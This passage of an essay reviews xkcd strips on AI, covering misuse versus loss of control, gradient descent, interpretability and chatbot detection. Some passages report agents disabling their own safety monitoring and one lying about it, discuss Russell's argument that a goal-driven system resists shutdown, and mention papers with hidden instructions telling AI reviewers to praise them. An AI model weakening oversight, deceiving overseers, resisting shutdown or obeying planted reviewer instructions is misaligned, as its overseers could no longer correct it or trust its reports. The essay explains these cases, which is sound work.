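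OpenAI's arrangement differs in two ways. OpenAI sets firm boundaries that a user's instructions cannot override, so at least some prohibitions rank above obedience. The model is also supposed to serve what people value, and their instructions are usually the clearest sign of that, so deleting someone's only copy of a file would not count as faithful service. Self-protection isn't among the five values, so on paper the arrangement can match only the first and third rows, where self-protection comes last. Whether it avoids the hellscape depends on which harms the boundaries cover and whether the model recognises them.

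### Who the machines give power to

*Robot Future* (xkcd 1968, March 2018) is a timeline that starts at "now". At the next mark, AI can control unstoppable swarms of killer robots. Later it becomes self-aware and rebels, and three question marks follow. Munroe labels the stretch after the rebellion as the part lots of people seem to worry about, and the stretch before it, when the swarms exist and still obey, as "the part I'm worried about". In the title text, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1968*, the speaker points out that flying robots already kill people and worries about "who the machines give power to".

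First-person strips can mislead, but Munroe had been making this point for years. In *More Accurate* (652, 2009), Cueball tries to save a woman called Sarah from a robot assassin, as in the film *The Terminator*. He is promising to fight for her when a missile kills them both, and the last panel shows a drone. According to the title text, as quoted in explain xkcd's *652*, "actual fleets of robot assassins" patrol the skies. People flew those drones by remote control, so "robot" was a stretch, but that helps his case because the machines were deadly without any will of their own. His 2012 robot apocalypse article also singled out military drones as a real danger, and in the title text of *Machine Learning Captcha* (2228, 2019), the robots' owners are hunting for the disloyal.

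explain xkcd goes further and suggests that Munroe trusts a conscious AI more than he trusts people. The timeline doesn't show that. He puts question marks after the rebellion, which is hardly an endorsement.

People who study AI risk call Munroe's worry "misuse", meaning harm done by people who direct an AI. The other worry is "loss of control", meaning harm done by an AI acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

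The case for worrying about misuse has grown stronger since 2018. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments agreed only on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Experts have two years to produce a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Some of the governments most able to build the swarms are therefore resisting binding limits on them.

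The timeline is weaker on loss of control, because Munroe places it after the machines become self-aware and rebel. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had rejected that view more than three years earlier in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), where he wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

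Russell starts from the fact that people usually leave something out when they state a goal. A system that pursues the stated goal very well will sacrifice whatever they left out if doing so helps even slightly, much as Weld and Etzioni's program sacrificed the files. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he adds that such a system has a reason to resist being switched off. A robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is off, so it has to stay on to do its job. Neither step requires the machine to feel anything or resent anyone. If Russell is right, loss of control could begin well before the point where Munroe drew it, while the machines are still trying to do as they were told.

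Small cases of this kind have now occurred. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, describes two incidents in which the company's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. It is therefore unclear whether Russell's mechanism was responsible, and two incidents are too few to show how often this happens. But they do show that an AI can undermine human oversight during ordinary work, without a rebellion or killer robots.

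Russell treats the two worries as compatible. He also appears in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to support a ban on autonomous weapons, in which tiny drones kill people chosen by the drones' unseen owners. The wiki recommends the film as a way to explore the theme of *Robot Future*.

Addressing one of these worries can make the other worse. An AI that always accepts orders and correction from the people in charge is less likely to escape their control, but it is also more useful to a dictator. An AI that refuses harmful orders would frustrate the dictator, but if it is wrong about what is harmful, it will also refuse the people trying to correct it. The strip about Asimov's laws makes a good case for refusal, but Munroe refers readers to Asimov's stories for what happens when the robot's judgement is wrong.

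## How fairly do the strips describe machine learning, hype and chatbots?

Most of today's AI learns from examples rather than obeying written laws as Asimov's robots do, and *Machine Learning* (1838, May 2017) is Munroe's picture of how that works. A man with a canoe paddle stands on a heap that looks like compost, with a funnel marked "data" at one end and a box marked "answers" at the other. He tells a visitor that you pour the data into "this big pile of linear algebra" and collect the answers on the other side. When the visitor asks what happens if the answers are wrong, he replies, "Just stir the pile until they start looking right."

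The title text, as quoted in explain xkcd's *1838*, adds that the pile soaks up data and goes mushy over time, "so it's technically recurrent". A recurrent neural network processes its input piece by piece and feeds its own results back in, so earlier pieces affect how it processes later ones. Earlier data also affects what Munroe's pile does next, but only because the pile is rotting. The pun was topical because recurrent networks were then standard for machine translation. A month later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design without recurrence, and today's chatbots are based on it.

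Language Log's *Machine learning* (2017) called the strip "slightly unfair, but funny". The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, said he had just applied for the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a graphics processor for his own machine-learning work.

### Which way to stir

The strip is unfair in describing training as stirring, because training changes a model's weights in a particular direction. For example, a simple model might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results. If both weights start at 1, the input (2, 1) gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error, a common measure of error, is (3 − 5)² = 4.

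Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. This slope is 2 × (output − target) × the input that the weight multiplies, which comes to −8 for the first weight and −4 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. The program moves each weight in the opposite direction to its slope, by the size of the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights rise by 0.8 and 0.4 to (1.8, 1.4), and the output becomes 1.8 × 2 + 1.4 × 1 = 5. The program therefore knows which way to change each weight, while the man with the paddle doesn't know which way to push. Training a large network involves the same calculation for billions of weights at once.

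Hitting 5 exactly depended on the step size. With a step size of 0.2, the output jumps to 7, then back to 3, and keeps alternating between the two. With 0.3, it jumps to 9, and the error doubles with each further step. The best step size is easy to calculate in an example this small. In a large network, people usually try several and keep the one that works, which is much closer to what the comic describes.

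The new weights also fit only one example. Suppose the true rule is to double the first number and add the second. The right answer for (1, 3) is then 5, but the trained model gives 6. Infinitely many pairs of weights turn (2, 1) into 5, and one example isn't enough to show which pair is right. Practitioners therefore hold some examples back from training and test the model on those. The man on the heap has no such test, so he can't tell whether answers that look right are correct.

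Someone also has to choose the answers that a program is trained to give. A reader of explain xkcd imagined a company that trains a program on its managers' past promotion decisions. The program learns the managers' prejudices along with their other judgments, and the next candidate to be passed over is told that the computer made the decision. Another reader thought this had nothing to do with the comic, but the comic's phrase "looking right" does leave open who judges the answers.

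Liberman also pointed out that the phrase "pile of linear algebra" leaves out the need for non-linear steps. Without them, several layers of weighted sums are equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying by six. A single layer cannot detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, because if either switch alone raises the score enough for a yes, both together raise it further. One non-linear step solves the problem. The network counts the switches that are on, then separately subtracts one from that count and replaces a negative result with zero. Subtracting twice the second number from the first gives 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise.

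Still, most of the computation in machine learning is linear algebra. Liberman attributes the revival of neural networks mainly to chips, originally designed for video games, that do linear algebra very fast.

### Alchemy

The strip is right that practitioners often cannot explain why a model works. They lack an explanation of what the finished weights do and of why one way of training succeeds where another fails. But they know the training procedure exactly, so the claim on the wiki explain xkcd that pouring and stirring is close to most experts' understanding goes too far.

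In December 2017, seven months after the strip, Ali Rahimi of Google made a similar complaint at NIPS, machine learning's leading conference. While accepting a prize for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier, he told the researchers there that their field had become "alchemy". He conceded that alchemists had invented useful things, including ways of making glass. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos but not for health care.

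One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers to a standard average and spread. Its inventors said it worked because each layer no longer had to adjust to shifting inputs, but Rahimi objected that nobody had shown this. Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise after the rescaling to bring the shifts back. The networks still trained well. The technique worked even though the accepted explanation was probably wrong, which makes it one of the closest real cases to Munroe's compost heap.

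Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and that demanding theory first had already led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade. The history Liberman gave under his post offers some support for this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert recognised that non-linear steps would overcome the limits of simple networks, but wrongly claimed that nobody could find a way to train networks that had them. LeCun and Rahimi agreed that practice had outrun theory but disagreed about how much that mattered, which the strip doesn't address.

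Nine years later, researchers still cannot fully explain what happens inside trained networks, and two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It draws on Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested, where the simple method of directly steering the model's internal activity had proved more effective than complex ones. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are doing better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them, but the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. Researchers can therefore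 now interpret parts of what happens inside a model, which readers would not learn from the comic.

People sometimes use the strip to explain failures that have a simpler cause. According to a reader of explain xkcd, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, reposted it in his newsletter in February 2024, when ChatGPT began answering people in gibberish. OpenAI soon traced the fault to a bug that made the software pick slightly wrong numbers on some graphics processors when it chose the next word. Engineers fixed it as they would any other bug. Marcus's general point about unpredictable systems was fair, but this wasn't a good example of it.

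### Programmers to the rescue

xkcd's *Here to Help* (2017), number 1831, appeared sixteen days before the compost-heap strip and shows the kind of person who might own the system in it. Megan says that her field has been struggling with a problem for years, and Cueball arrives with a laptop to solve it "with algorithms". Six months later he announces that the problem is really hard. In the title text, someone reminds him that they told him so, and he replies that now that he has tried, they know it is hard.

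A reader of explain xkcd's page on *1831* defended Cueball by pointing out that proving a problem is at least as hard as certain famous ones is a real result in computer science. But Cueball gives up without proving anything.

Overconfident coders like this do exist. McIntosh remembers himself, when he worked among biologists, as "a young know-it-all coder". More eminent people have also been overconfident about other fields. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

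But people in Cueball's position now sometimes succeed. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement, after biologists had worked on the problem for some fifty years. Two of its makers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. They had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, so the field's own work contributed to the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, has also proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The strip's portrayal of Cueball's manners is still fair, but such attempts no longer reliably end with the newcomer admitting that the problem is hard.

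*Trained a Neural Net* (2173, July 2019) is about passing off people's work as a machine's. White Hat, another regular, is impressed that Cueball has trained a neural net to sort their photos. According to the caption, anyone who does a task by hand can technically claim to have trained a neural net to do it, since a brain is a network of neurons. In the title text, Cueball has trained two more neural nets to answer support tickets, and their names, Emily and Kevin, suggest that they are people.

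explain xkcd's *2173* compares this with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, and with Engineer.ai, a company that advertised automated app development while people did the work. The joke is also half true of honest machine learning. A program that sorts photos usually learns from pictures that people have already sorted, and websites have collected such labels from visitors through tests like the one in *Machine Learning Captcha*.

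### The classifier that approves of its makers

*AI Methodology* (2451) appeared on 16 April 2021. Two days later, halheinrich posted a strip on AI to the Harvard course forum, probably this one. In the strip, Cueball admits during a talk that some people have questioned his team's AI-based methods. The team has therefore trained a classifier on good and bad methodology sections, and "it says ours is fine". His chart shows a hump of ordinary scores and, far to the right, a single bar marked by an arrow.

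In xkcd's *AI Methodology*, the researchers whose competence is in doubt built the AI that judges their work, so its approval is no more reliable than their own. According to the title text, this AI has learned that odd spacing and accents are apparently the key to good research, and the team has built another AI to work out where to add them.

Real models also pick up irrelevant clues of this kind. The explain xkcd page on comic 2451 describes a cancer model that checked whether the hospital's name included the words "cancer center". The wiki gives no source, but John Zech and colleagues documented a similar problem in 2018. Their network for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, so the hospital system was a useful clue in training, and the network often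 did worse on images from elsewhere.

The wiki also says that judging a methodology section would take an AI with general, human-like intelligence. This is out of date, since language models now read papers and raise sensible objections to them. It is less certain that they act on those objections. In *BadScientist*, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to write papers with invented results and no experiments behind them, then gave the papers to language models to review. The models often flagged signs of fabrication and still gave scores high enough for acceptance. These papers were designed to deceive, so the study doesn't show how models treat honest work, and newer models may be stricter.

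Even the scenario in the title text has nearly happened. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews, hidden from human readers in white text or tiny type.

Language Log's *Meta-methodology* (2021) reprinted the strip beside a link to an article by Liberman and Kenneth Church subtitled "On Beyond Alchemy". Rahimi's word "alchemy" was still in use more than three years after his talk.

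### Accused of being a chatbot

By 2025 people were accusing one another of passing off a machine's work as their own, the reverse of the suspicion in *Trained a Neural Net*. *Disclaimer* (3126, August 2025) is about someone whose careful forum posts look like ChatGPT's. In the title text, which the forum thread *xkcd #3126* reproduces, the narrator replies "Unfortunately for both of us, you are wrong" to an accuser who thinks no human would write and edit hundreds of words about Tom Bombadil, with formatting, fancy punctuation and two uses of "delve".

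Bombadil is a character in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the dwarves of Moria "delved too greedily and too deep", so a Tolkien fan has a good reason to use the word "delve". A reader in the thread quoted the disclaimer as "Not ChatGPT output. I'm just like this", and predicted that someone would soon accidentally paste it into a forum along with the chatbot's offer of further help. A chatbot can write such a disclaimer too, so it doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

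The situation does occur in real life. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* describes Bryan Vance, who spends 40 hours a week on a newsletter about saving money. A Reddit user accused him of using ChatGPT because his long dashes, which he had typed himself, were supposedly "not possible to replicate on a normal keyboard".

McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as people did in standard essays. The difference is real, but it is poor evidence that any one writer used AI. If GPT-4.1 wrote a tenth of the text on a forum and the same ratio held, people would still have typed nearly three quarters of the dashes.

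Automatic detectors look at more than punctuation. According to the McGill article, they measure how predictable the wording is and how much the sentences vary, on the theory that chatbots write more regularly than people. The student who wrote the article found that her own writing was regular too, and she gave up semicolons, groups of three and consecutive long sentences to avoid being flagged.

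Her caution was reasonable, given the early detectors. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use more common words, which makes their text more predictable. The best detectors have since improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the strongest commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on longer passages.

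Some people are also very good at recognising chatbot text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to judge 300 articles. The majority verdict of five annotators who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article, whereas people with little experience of chatbots did hardly better than guessing. The Bombadil fan's post runs to hundreds of words, so a good detector or a few experienced readers could probably clear him, but the stranger who accuses him in a forum often lacks that experience and hasn't used a good detector.

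In *AI* (948), from 2011, Megan said that computers couldn't manage five minutes of normal conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

Munroe seems to have drawn few other strips about chatbots, and *Disclaimer* is the clearest example. He put AI in his titles more often before ChatGPT than after it. Between June 2016 and June 2022, eight titles in xkcd's archive included "AI", "machine learning" or "neural net", but none did from then until early November 2025. None of the 72 titles from the first half of 2026 in explain xkcd's *Comics from 2026* mentions a chatbot, a coding agent or a generated image. Titles don't always reveal a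 strip's subject, though, and that of *Disclaimer* doesn't.
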